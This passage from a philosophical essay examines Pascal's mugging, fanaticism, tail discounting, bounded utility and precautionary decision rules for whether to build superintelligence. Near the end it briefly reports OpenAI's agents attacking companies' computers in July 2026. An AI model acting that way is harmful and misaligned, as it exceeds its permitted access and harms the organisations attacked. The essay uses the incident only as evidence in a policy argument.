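Pascal loses because he names a probability before the mugger names the prize. He is more careful earlier in the conversation, when he thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would come back with 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would come back with 20,000, because he doubts that the man has that much. Pascal could protect himself by always lowering his credence at least as fast as the promised reward rises. That makes some sense with muggers, since a liar can promise a large reward as easily as a small one. But it would be absurd as a rule for all claims, because the more people lived on Earth, the less Pascal could believe an astronomer who warned of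 an asteroid that would kill them all.

### The argument from future people

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom makes a serious argument that also multiplies a small probability by an enormous prize. It has four premises:

1. If humanity avoids extinction, an enormous number of people may still live. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each of them lives for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives.
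2. Extinction would prevent all of those lives.
3. A good life in the distant future is worth as much as a good life now, and the values of separate lives add up.
4. The value of an act is its expected value, however small the probabilities involved.

Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸,

or a hundred million lives. Few other things that a government or charity could do would save as many. The total is also cautious by Bostrom's standards, because it assumes that nobody ever leaves the Earth, and he gives far larger totals for a civilisation that spreads through space.

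People who hold a person-affecting view reject the third premise. They think outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to bring 10¹⁶ people into existence harms no one. But people who accept all four premises may still feel something has gone wrong, because the same calculation applies to much smaller probabilities. At 10⁻¹⁵, a measure would still be worth ten lives. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses this to construct a new mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The mugger relies on how large humanity's future might be and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it, rather than on magic.

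### A thousand good trades

Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some prize so large that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the certain good. Kosonen (2025) gives a simple case in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. One charity will certainly save one life, and another has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people, which is ten lives on average. Someone who maximises expected value has to choose the second charity, knowing that one person will die and that the money will almost certainly achieve nothing.

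Most people find that absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why with a story about someone who has one year left to live. The devil offers him ten happy years instead, with a slightly lower chance of getting them, and death that night if he is unlucky. Then the devil offers a hundred years at a slightly lower chance still, and so on. In the original story each trade lowers the chance by 0.1% and the devil makes 50,000 trades. If each trade multiplies the chance by 0.99, a thousand are enough:

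| Trades accepted | Happy years | Chance of getting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 90% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 500 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.004%, or about 1 in 23,000 |

Every trade looks worth taking, since it makes the prize ten times larger and removes only a hundredth of the chance of winning it. But someone who accepts them all has swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. He would have done much better to stop after ten trades, with a 90% chance of ten billion years. Wherever he stops, though, he turns down a trade on the same terms as those he has just accepted.

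Beckstead and Thomas prove that the difficulty doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Anyone who ranks gambles of this kind has to do at least one of three things: accept fanaticism (which they call recklessness), sometimes refuse a slight drop in probability however much larger the prize becomes, or give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

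### What each way out costs

Fanatics run into trouble with the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 happy lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The average prize is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. A fanatic therefore prefers playing the game to any prize that she could win in it, and will wish she could play again however the coin lands.

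Kosonen describes how someone could profit from this. Suppose a fanatic has a ticket for a slightly better game, with one extra happy life in every prize. Once she learns what she has won, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a turn at the ordinary game. She foresees this, so she will pay $50 beforehand to rule out the exchange. She has then paid to keep a ticket she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

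Infinite prizes are an even bigger problem. If a fanatic prefers a tiny chance of some vast finite prize to any certain good, she must also prefer the same chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that is almost sure that infinite value is impossible and must divide its resources between building a utopia and searching for infinite value anyway. Fanatics would spend nearly everything on the search until they had no doubt left that it would fail. For people alive now, pursuing infinite value might differ little from pursuing vast finite value, because humanity has to survive to achieve either. But a fanatic's main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to provide infinite happiness, rather than the risk of lung cancer.

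Someone who refuses one of the devil's trades avoids these problems, but has to explain the refusal. Beckstead and Thomas test such a refusal with a raffle ticket that has a 10% chance of winning and saves 1,000 lives if it wins. An improved ticket saves 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where it wins and 999 in the rest. That seems clearly better, since the only downside is a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer life. A further improvement raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998. After a thousand such improvements, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone unwilling to give up any of the 10% chance for a larger prize will say that this ticket is no better than the first, so he has to reject at least one of the improvements.

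Giving up transitivity lets the man on his deathbed prefer every ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first ticket to the last. The devil could exploit that too, by charging a small fee for each trade and another to give the man his first ticket back, then starting again until the man had no money left. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it fair for people to take that option more seriously because of the paradox.

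### Why Wilkinson accepts fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives. He starts with a case that makes it look terrible. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future of the universe. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson's own intuition is that the donor should buy the bednets.

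He doesn't trust that intuition, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a 1% risk, but they are weaker support for taking 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ seriously, because a person who wrongly treats 1% as zero might be right to treat a far smaller number that way.

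Wilkinson's better argument concerns things that nobody can affect. Kosonen presents a version with a planet some 500 light years away, and small numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose that someone can either create one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. Meanwhile, the distant planet will have no happy lives if the gamble would win. If the gamble would lose, the planet will have some number of happy lives from 1 to 10, and each number has a 9% chance. The totals for both places are then:

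| Happy lives in total | Chance with the certain life | Chance with the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it is better overall. If events on a planet beyond anyone's reach are irrelevant to what people on Earth should do, the gamble must also be better when there is no such planet. The same argument works for a 1 in a million chance of 1,000,001 lives, or for any probability, however small. People who reject fanaticism therefore have to let remote events affect their choices. Wilkinson compares this to an old objection in population ethics, that nobody should have to study ancient Egypt to decide what to do today.

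But Kosonen shows that the principle about distant planets can't be right without some restriction. Suppose that someone tosses a dime until it lands heads, and that Earth and the planet each receive the St Petersburg prize. The prize is 2 happy lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. In a second arrangement, a penny toss also decides which place gets a single life, and the other gets one less than twice the St Petersburg prize. Considered alone, each place is worse off, because its chance of 2 lives becomes an equal chance of 1, its chance of 4 becomes an equal chance of 3, and so on. If the other place were always irrelevant, the second arrangement would therefore be worse overall. But the total number of lives is the same in both arrangements, however the coins land. Defenders of fanaticism can limit the principle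 to places whose outcomes are independent of ours, and fanaticism still follows, but then they need a reason for the limit. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive.

Remaining undecided about fanaticism can also lead to it. Some philosophers think that a person who is unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories by expected utility, as one weighs uncertain outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who does this and gives any credence to a fanatical theory ends up with fanatical preferences. They see this partly as a reason to doubt that way of handling moral uncertainty.

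The dispute matters for Bostrom's argument. According to a summary of Wilkinson's article, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count objections to fanaticism among the strongest arguments against strong longtermism, the view that the most important effects of present actions are on the far future.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, an idea the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in a letter of 1714. Monton's reason is that people live only once. Maximising expected value is a good policy for someone who makes the same bet a huge number of times, because the wins and losses average out. Nobody lives long enough for that to happen with bets that win once in a quadrillion tries.

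Wilkinson grants that this is plausible when people's own lives are at stake, but replies that how well the world goes depends on decisions by countless people, and when that many people take small chances, some eventually succeed. That is a reasonable answer for charities whose successes and failures are independent of one another. It works less well for extinction, because everyone who tries to prevent it succeeds or fails together, and humanity wouldn't be around to make up the loss with later successes.

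A more basic problem with Monton's proposal is that people can divide an outcome into as many more specific ones as they like. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of tiny chances of countless slightly different ways to spend them, and that a person who ignored each of those chances would have no reason to want the ten years. Likewise, someone could split a 10% chance of extinction from AI into a billion detailed scenarios, each with a chance of one in ten billion, and ignore them all.

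They suggest a fix called tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end, except to break ties. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, a person would ignore the very best outcomes if their combined probability was below that, and would treat the very worst outcomes the same way. A 10% chance of extinction would then count in full, even if it were divided into many scenarios that were each very unlikely.

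The proposal still gives strange verdicts near the cut-off. A chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives would be no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above it, of creating one. The cut-off also doesn't prevent fanatical choices at slightly higher probabilities. Someone who refuses to give up a guaranteed good for any prize at a chance of 1 in 100,000 might still give it up for a large enough prize at 1.1 in 100,000, which hardly seems more sensible. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the proposal leads either to verdicts like these or to circular preferences, and that letting the cut-off vary with the context doesn't help.

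Kosonen also discusses a variant in which people ignore only the outcomes they know won't happen. Under this rule, Pascal could keep his wallet if he knows that muggers don't have magic powers, but people could ignore extinction from AI only if they know that AI won't cause it. Even an ordinary probability cut-off may not justify dismissing the distant future. According to a summary of her *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen thinks longtermism still holds when people discount small probabilities.

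### Putting a ceiling on value

People can also take every probability at face value but hold that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, which decision theorists call bounded utility. Suppose that nothing could be worth more to Pascal than a million happy days. The mugger's offer is then worth at most 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰ days, much less than his wallet. A limit also weakens Bostrom's argument. If even the longest and happiest future is worth no more than 10 billion lives, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at most a hundred lives instead of a hundred million.

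Many economists assume bounded utility, and Kosonen notes that the standard axioms for maximising expected utility typically require it. A bound on value is plausible for one person's pleasures, because the ten-billionth happy year might add very little to a life. It is much less plausible for the lives of separate people. Beckstead and Thomas argue that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty couldn't become trivial just because many wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago. They find a lower limit on how bad things can be even less plausible, because further years of suffering don't seem to matter less and less.

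A ceiling also leads to odd choices among ordinary probabilities. Suppose ten billion happy years would bring someone very close to the ceiling, and he can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives him ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives him 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. With the ceiling, he should choose the first, because the extra happy years are worth less to him than avoiding one more second of misery.

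The ceiling can even make people pay attention to far-fetched possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations suffered terribly and hid the evidence. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already close to the ceiling, so helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. If the theory is true, helping a few people would add much more. The utopians might therefore choose a policy that helps a few people if the theory is true over one that helps everyone if, as is likely, it is false.

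A ceiling on value has to be low enough to prevent fanaticism. Kosonen points out that people with a very high ceiling may still make choices that look fanatical. Pascal, for example, would still hand over his wallet if his ceiling were 10¹⁸ happy days. Nobody has an independent way of finding out where the ceiling is.

### If the danger never ends

Bostrom's argument assumes that if humanity avoids extinction, it will probably have a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this may not be so if the risk of extinction stays high. That could make the argument fail regardless of how people should treat small probabilities.

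Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is 20% in each one. The chance of surviving the present century is 0.8, the chance of surviving the next one as well is 0.8², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

0.8v + 0.8²v + 0.8³v + … = (0.8 ÷ 0.2)v = 4v.

If people removed this century's risk entirely but the risk in later centuries stayed at 20%, the value would rise to

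v + 0.8v + 0.8²v + … = 5v.

The gain is only v. If a billion people are alive at a time and each lives for a century, v is a billion lives, a ten-millionth of the 10¹⁶ in Bostrom's calculation. Lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10⁻⁸ × 5v, or 50 lives, instead of a hundred million.

When the risk of extinction is higher in every century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is less valuable. If the risk is 1% per century, that reduction adds v, the value of one century. If the risk is 20% per century, it adds only 0.05v, because humanity will probably not last long afterwards. People who expect a high risk from some cause in every century therefore can't simply add the astronomical value of the future to their case for preventing extinction now.

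The usual reply is that the risk will fall. Humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, which could end once people learn to control their most powerful technologies or settle so many planets that no single disaster could kill everyone. The table shows the value of removing this century's risk if the risk stays at 20% per century for some time and then drops to 0.1%.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Value of removing this century's risk |
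| --- | --- |
| This century only | 200v |
| 10 centuries | about 28v |
| 20 centuries | about 4v |
| For ever | v |

So the reply works only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterward is very low. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence that risk will fall so steeply. A superintelligence under human control might lower the risk by helping people prevent other disasters, but people might also use it to invent new weapons. Those who think the distant future makes AI risk overwhelmingly important need a reason to expect the safer outcome, and the size of the possible future isn't such a reason.

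### How small the chance from AI really is

People sometimes dismiss concern about AI as a case of Pascal's mugging. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, some writers use the term for anything with high stakes, when it should apply only if the probability is also very small. Pascal put the probability that the mugger would keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38%, is about 38 trillion times as high. Yudkowsky's case against building superintelligence doesn't depend on small probabilities either.

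If the chance of AI killing everyone is 1% or 10%, the case for reducing it doesn't depend on counting future generations. A measure that lowered the chance from 1% to 0.99% would save, on average, 800,000 people alive today. Someone who rejects fanaticism, ignores every probability below one in a million and thinks value has an upper limit could still support such a measure.

Removing a one in a trillion risk of extinction would save less than a hundredth of one present life on average. It could be valued at 10,000 lives only by counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, which requires all four of his premises and an answer to Thorstad. It would also be hard to tell whether a measure against so small a risk helped at all. A ban on some line of AI research might have a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, and a similar chance of causing it by delaying a system that would have stopped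 an engineered plague. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell which chance is larger. With a 1% risk, people can at least look for signs of whether a safety measure works.

Whether an argument is Pascalian depends on how much the proposed action would change the probability of extinction, so people with a high p(doom) may make Pascalian arguments too. A person who puts extinction at 10% still relies on a tiny probability if she asks for money for a project that would lower that figure by one in a trillion. (Whether one person's work could achieve more than that is a separate question.) Beckstead and Thomas observe that no natural boundary separates small probabilities from tiny ones, but anyone asked to fund such a project can begin by counting only the benefits to people alive now. If those benefits justify the cost, as Shulman and Thornley argue they do for their package of measures,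 the project's supporters don't need to settle the dispute about fanaticism.

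## Does the precautionary principle settle the matter?

Most of the calculations so far need a probability, and a government deciding what to do about AI may not have one that it trusts. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. It is a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, people want such rules partly because of past mistakes, such as those made with asbestos. Regulators long disregarded its danger because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time someone had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

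### Weak and strong forms

The best-known weak form comes from the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations environmental conference produced in 1992. Under the declaration, states facing serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. A stronger form dates from 1998, when about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Their statement calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

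Many versions fall in between. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), borrows a list of four from his colleague Richard Stewart. The last column of this table applies each to AI.

| Version | Rule | What it could mean for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a serious harm doesn't rule out regulation | Governments may act before anyone proves that people would lose control |
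| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Companies stop well short of the capabilities that worry researchers |
| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Every company adopts the most effective safeguards that any company has |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Nobody builds superintelligence until its builders show that it is safe |

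Sunstein calls the weak forms a truism, since people guard against uncertain dangers every day, but he thinks they are worth repeating. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. The weak forms are a good answer to anyone who says the same about AI. However, they don't help a government choose between funding more research and banning superintelligence, because they are compatible with both.

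### Building now or waiting

Decision theorists have tried to make the stronger forms of the principle precise by turning them into rules for choosing without probabilities. Suppose a government has to decide whether to build superintelligence now or wait. If the machines are dangerous, building now is worth −1,000 and waiting is worth 0, because waiting lets people discover the danger and not build. If the machines are safe, building now is worth 100 and waiting is worth 40, because the benefits arrive later and some people miss them.

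| | Machines are dangerous | Machines are safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | −1,000 | 100 |
| Wait | 0 | 40 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of building is −1,000 and the worst outcome of waiting is 0, so a government that follows maximin waits.

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the act with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available choice. If the machines are dangerous, waiting is best, and building falls short of it by 0 − (−1,000) = 1,000. If they are safe, building is best, and waiting falls short by 100 − 40 = 60. Waiting has the smaller worst-case shortfall, so the government waits under this rule too.

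To compare expected values, the government needs a probability p that the machines are dangerous:

Build now: −1,000 × p + 100 × (1 − p) = 100 − 1,100p
Wait: 0 × p + 40 × (1 − p) = 40 − 40p

Building is better than waiting if 100 − 1,100p is greater than 40 − 40p, which is true when p is below about 5.7%. At a 1% risk, building is worth 89 and waiting 39.6. At 10%, building is worth −10 and waiting 36.

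Under all three rules, therefore, someone who puts the chance of danger at 10% should wait, and needs no special principle to justify caution. The rules give different answers only when the chance of danger is below 5.7%. Under maximin, the government would wait even if that chance were one in a trillion, or if a safe superintelligence were worth a million instead of 100.

Minimax regret is less extreme because it counts forgone benefits. If building safely were worth more than 1,040, waiting could turn out more than 1,000 worse than building, and the rule would favor building. But it still doesn't depend on how likely each state is. With two acts and two states, it always gives the same answer as expected value would if each state had a 50% chance. A government that uses it here in effect treats dangerous and safe machines as equally likely.

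The two rules can also differ on which act is cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover by itself or die whatever people do. The iron would harm animals that drink the water. This harm is valued at −5, and the death of the lake at −12.

| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
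| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people should do nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. Under minimax regret, they should add the iron, because it can fall short of the best choice by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7. Hansson sides with maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret and recommend measures that do some good even if they fail at their main purpose. The policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against AI risk, such as preparing for pandemics, are of this kind. Like the iron, AI safety measures cost something and may not work, so people who are told only to be cautious still don't know whether to take them.

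### When waiting is dangerous too

Sunstein rejects the strong form of the principle because it forbids every option, including doing nothing, rather than because it is too cautious. Every option carries some risk. Nobody can show that superintelligence would be safe, but waiting is also risky, because people may die of diseases that AI would have cured, or a less careful developer may build it first. If a possible risk is enough to prohibit something, the principle forbids a government from building superintelligence and also from waiting.

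He thinks people find the principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, and they notice dangers that come easily to mind. They also tend to trust nature more than new technology and forget that regulation has side effects. Someone who has just read about AI agents breaking into a company's computers can easily picture a disaster, but won't have read about the people who would have lived if a cure had come sooner. However, these biases show only that people might overrate the danger of building AI. The death of everyone is still a much greater loss than a delay in curing diseases.

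The objection is stronger when the risks on both sides are equally bad. Suppose it is also possible that the machines would be safe and that, without them, an engineered plague would kill everyone.

| | Machines are dangerous | Machines are safe | Machines are safe and needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | −1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait | 0 | 40 | −1,000 |

Now the worst outcome is −1,000 for both acts, so maximin can't choose between them. Minimax regret even favours building, because waiting could turn out 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100 worse than building, while building could turn out only 1,000 worse than waiting. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the plague is enough to produce these results, because neither rule takes account of probabilities. And it is easy to imagine a way in which almost any act, including waiting or building, might end in disaster.

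Expected value doesn't have this problem. If there is a 10% chance that the machines are dangerous and a chance q that they are safe and needed, building is worth −10 and waiting is worth

0.10 × 0 + (0.90 − q) × 40 + q × (−1,000) = 36 − 1,040q.

Waiting is better as long as q is below about 4.4%. A far-fetched story about a plague barely affects the calculation, but a serious risk of one can change the decision.

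### When the worst case should decide

Hardly anyone defends maximin as a rule for all decisions. Suppose that one act will yield 7 or 6 and another 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin has to choose the first act, even if they are 99% sure that the second would yield 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule, using conditions that he takes from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them as follows:

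1. People have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very unreliable ones.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The acts that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. A homeowner pays a premium, which makes little difference to how they live, and avoids being ruined by a fire.

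AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities, because the estimates differ widely and have little support. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of those estimates strengthens one part of the case for maximin, which would lead to far stricter policies than they favour. But a rough estimate can make maximin unnecessary. If the estimate were 8% to 40%, for example, waiting would have the higher expected value throughout that range, on the figures in the first table.

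Most people would also agree that human extinction is unacceptable, though de Garis's Cosmists would not. But the guaranteed minimum must be acceptable too, and whether that condition is met depends on who is deciding. A company that stops building while its rivals carry on hasn't guaranteed anything. A treaty that all the leading countries kept to would come much closer to guaranteeing the 0 in the table, though it wouldn't protect anyone from engineered plagues.

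The outcomes on both sides must be realistic, a condition meant to exclude the one-in-a-trillion plague as well as the alien invasion. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars disagree about almost everything else in the principle but seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic threat. They find it harder to say what makes a threat realistic. David Resnik's version of the principle calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. He asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as that it has precedents and fits with what people already know. A threat can be plausible in this sense and still be very improbable. By his test, loss of control over AI and a rival building dangerous machines during a pause are both plausible.

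The condition about gains is the most disputed. The more people lose by waiting, the more probable the danger must be before waiting is better. If the loss from waiting when machines are safe is g, and the other numbers stay the same, the break-even probability is g ÷ (g + 1,000).

| Benefit forgone by waiting | Waiting has the higher expected value if the danger is above |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
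| 10 | 1% |
| 60 | 5.7% |
| 250 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

Someone who thinks people already live well enough, or that the benefits would be much the same if they came twenty years later, will put the forgone benefit near the top of this table and find Gardiner's condition easy to accept. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing will put it much lower, especially if they are old. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition as holding when some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. That would settle the matter for extinction, but a person who believed it without exception could never accept a realistic chance of extinction, whatever the benefit.

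Other philosophers doubt that any single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses Martin Peterson's argument that the principle becomes incoherent once it is precise enough to use as a decision rule. A precise rule that always favours the act with the lower chance of catastrophe would make people give up any benefit for the slightest reduction in risk. Allowing exceptions means specifying how large a benefit justifies how much risk, which looks a lot like cost-benefit analysis.

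### Catastrophes and proportion

Sunstein (2006) later proposed his own principle for the worst risks in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, arguing that it makes sense to take precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money immediately and bring benefits only in the distant future. And regulators sometimes have no probabilities to use, in which case following maximin may be the best they can do.

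The first two reasons support calculating expected value properly and acting on the result. Only the third calls for a different rule, and Sunstein's own objection to the strong form also applies to that rule whenever both options could end in catastrophe. His principle is still more useful than the strong form because it doesn't treat every possible harm as a reason to stop. For example, it covers the plague in the table but not a delay in curing baldness.

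Regulators more often rely on proportionality, the idea that the response should match the threat. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines on the precautionary principle require measures to be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, consistent with earlier measures, and based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Sunstein finds this mostly sensible. He suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. By this standard, the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is good grounds for requiring companies to report such incidents. Stopping all work on more capable systems would require better evidence that people could not contain a larger attack.

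However, proportionality brings back the problem the principle was supposed to solve, because nobody can say how much protection is proportionate without some idea of how likely the harm is. Rough grades such as "far-fetched" and "plausible" may be enough to choose measures that require little sacrifice. They are much less helpful for deciding whether to give up something worth 60 to avoid a chance of losing 1,000, since "plausible" could mean 1% or 30%.

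### Keeping the choice open

Waiting has another advantage that doesn't depend on maximin. A government that waits can still build the machines later, but it may be unable to undo the harm if it builds dangerous ones. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction, and he distinguishes two more useful meanings. Economists call a step irreversible if it removes flexibility that people may want later, and they call the value of that flexibility option value. Environmental ethicists use the word for losses that are different in kind, so that nothing could replace what is gone. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses. Disempowerment, which is permanent by definition, would be irreversible in the economists' sense.

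The first table already contains an option value, which appears if we add a third choice. Suppose that a government could also give up superintelligence for good, which is worth 0 whether or not the machines would have been safe. At an 8% chance of danger, the expected values are

Build now: 0.08 × (−1,000) + 0.92 × 100 = 12
Never build: 0
Wait, then build only if the machines are safe: 0.08 × 0 + 0.92 × 40 = 36.8

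If the government has to choose between building now and never building, it should build. If it can wait and find out, it should wait, and being able to wait is worth 36.8 − 12 = 24.8. More generally, someone who can't wait should build if the danger is below 9.1%, and someone who can wait should build only if it is below 5.7%.

The option is valuable only because people learn something while they wait. The calculation assumes that they find out for certain whether the machines are dangerous. If their research detected nine out of ten dangerous designs and never raised a false alarm, waiting would be worth 28.8 and would still be the best choice. If it detected only half of them, a design that passed would still have a 4.2% chance of being dangerous. That is too high to justify building for a reward of 40, so the government would never build, and waiting would be worth 0, which is less than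 building at once. The case for a pause is therefore much weaker if nobody does safety research during it than if many people do.

This reasoning is common in environmental law. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that when regulators know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm, they pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, such options could include tracking where the most powerful chips are, or building data centres that people can shut down quickly. These cost money now and can be useful even if a government never decides to stop AI development.

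But waiting can be irreversible too. People who die during a pause don't benefit from what comes after it, and a careful developer that stops may permanently lose its lead to a careless one. A ban might also be hard to lift, because the agencies that enforce it would have reasons to keep it and researchers would move on to other work. In the example with an 8% danger, waiting stops being the best choice if it has more than about a 2.4% chance of leading to a disaster worth −1,000 that building now would have prevented. So a government has to ask which options each act, including waiting, would close, and how likely it is to want them.

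### Losses without limit

Climate economists have had a similar dispute over whether catastrophes can overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard published what he called the dismal theorem. It concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes.

A tail is thick if the probability of a disaster falls slowly as the disaster gets worse. Suppose that there is a 1 in 10 chance of a loss of 10, a 1 in 100 chance of a loss of 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 1,000, and so on. The expected loss is

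10 × 1/10 + 100 × 1/100 + 1,000 × 1/1,000 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no limit, as in the St Petersburg game. If instead the probability falls a hundredfold each time the loss grows tenfold, starting from a 1 in 100 chance of losing 10, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 0.11. In the first case, the analyst's answer depends entirely on disasters so extreme and so rare that nobody has any data on them.

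Weitzman argued that thick tails naturally result from not knowing enough. Suppose the true distribution is a bell curve, which has thin tails, but people must estimate its width from a limited number of observations. They can't rule out that it is much wider than it looks. When they average over all the widths it might have, they get a curve with thick tails, even though the true distribution still has thin ones.

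Weitzman also needed losses to be able to grow without limit, although nobody can lose more than everything they have, so he assumed that well-being falls ever faster as people become poorer. For example, if well-being is −1/c, where c is a person's consumption as a share of today's level, it is −1 now, −10 if consumption falls to a tenth and −100 if it falls to a hundredth. It has no lower limit as consumption approaches zero. With a thick enough tail, there is then no limit to how much people should give up now to be certain of having slightly more later. Weitzman accepted that a limit on how bad things can get would make this amount finite. But the amount then depends heavily on where the limit is, and economists have little evidence about that.

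William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One of these is that people would give up almost anything to avoid even an extremely small chance of having nothing to consume, but in practice people accept small chances of death every day for modest benefits. Nordhaus also found that catastrophe occurred in his model only if the climate was very sensitive to carbon dioxide, the damage was very severe, and governments did nothing as the evidence mounted.

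Nordhaus's objection to unlimited losses also applies to AI. At $10 million per life, the death of all eight billion people is a finite loss of $80,000 trillion. The loss could grow without limit only if someone also counted an unlimited number of future people, or outcomes much worse than extinction, and they would then face the same problems as other fanatics. Nordhaus's point about governments responding in time is less reassuring for AI, because the climate changes over decades, whereas people might lose control of a superintelligence before they had collected much evidence. Weitzman's argument about unknown widths still holds. Like the possibility that a safety argument is flawed, it is a reason to give extreme outcomes more probability than a single best model would.

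### Outcomes that nobody has listed

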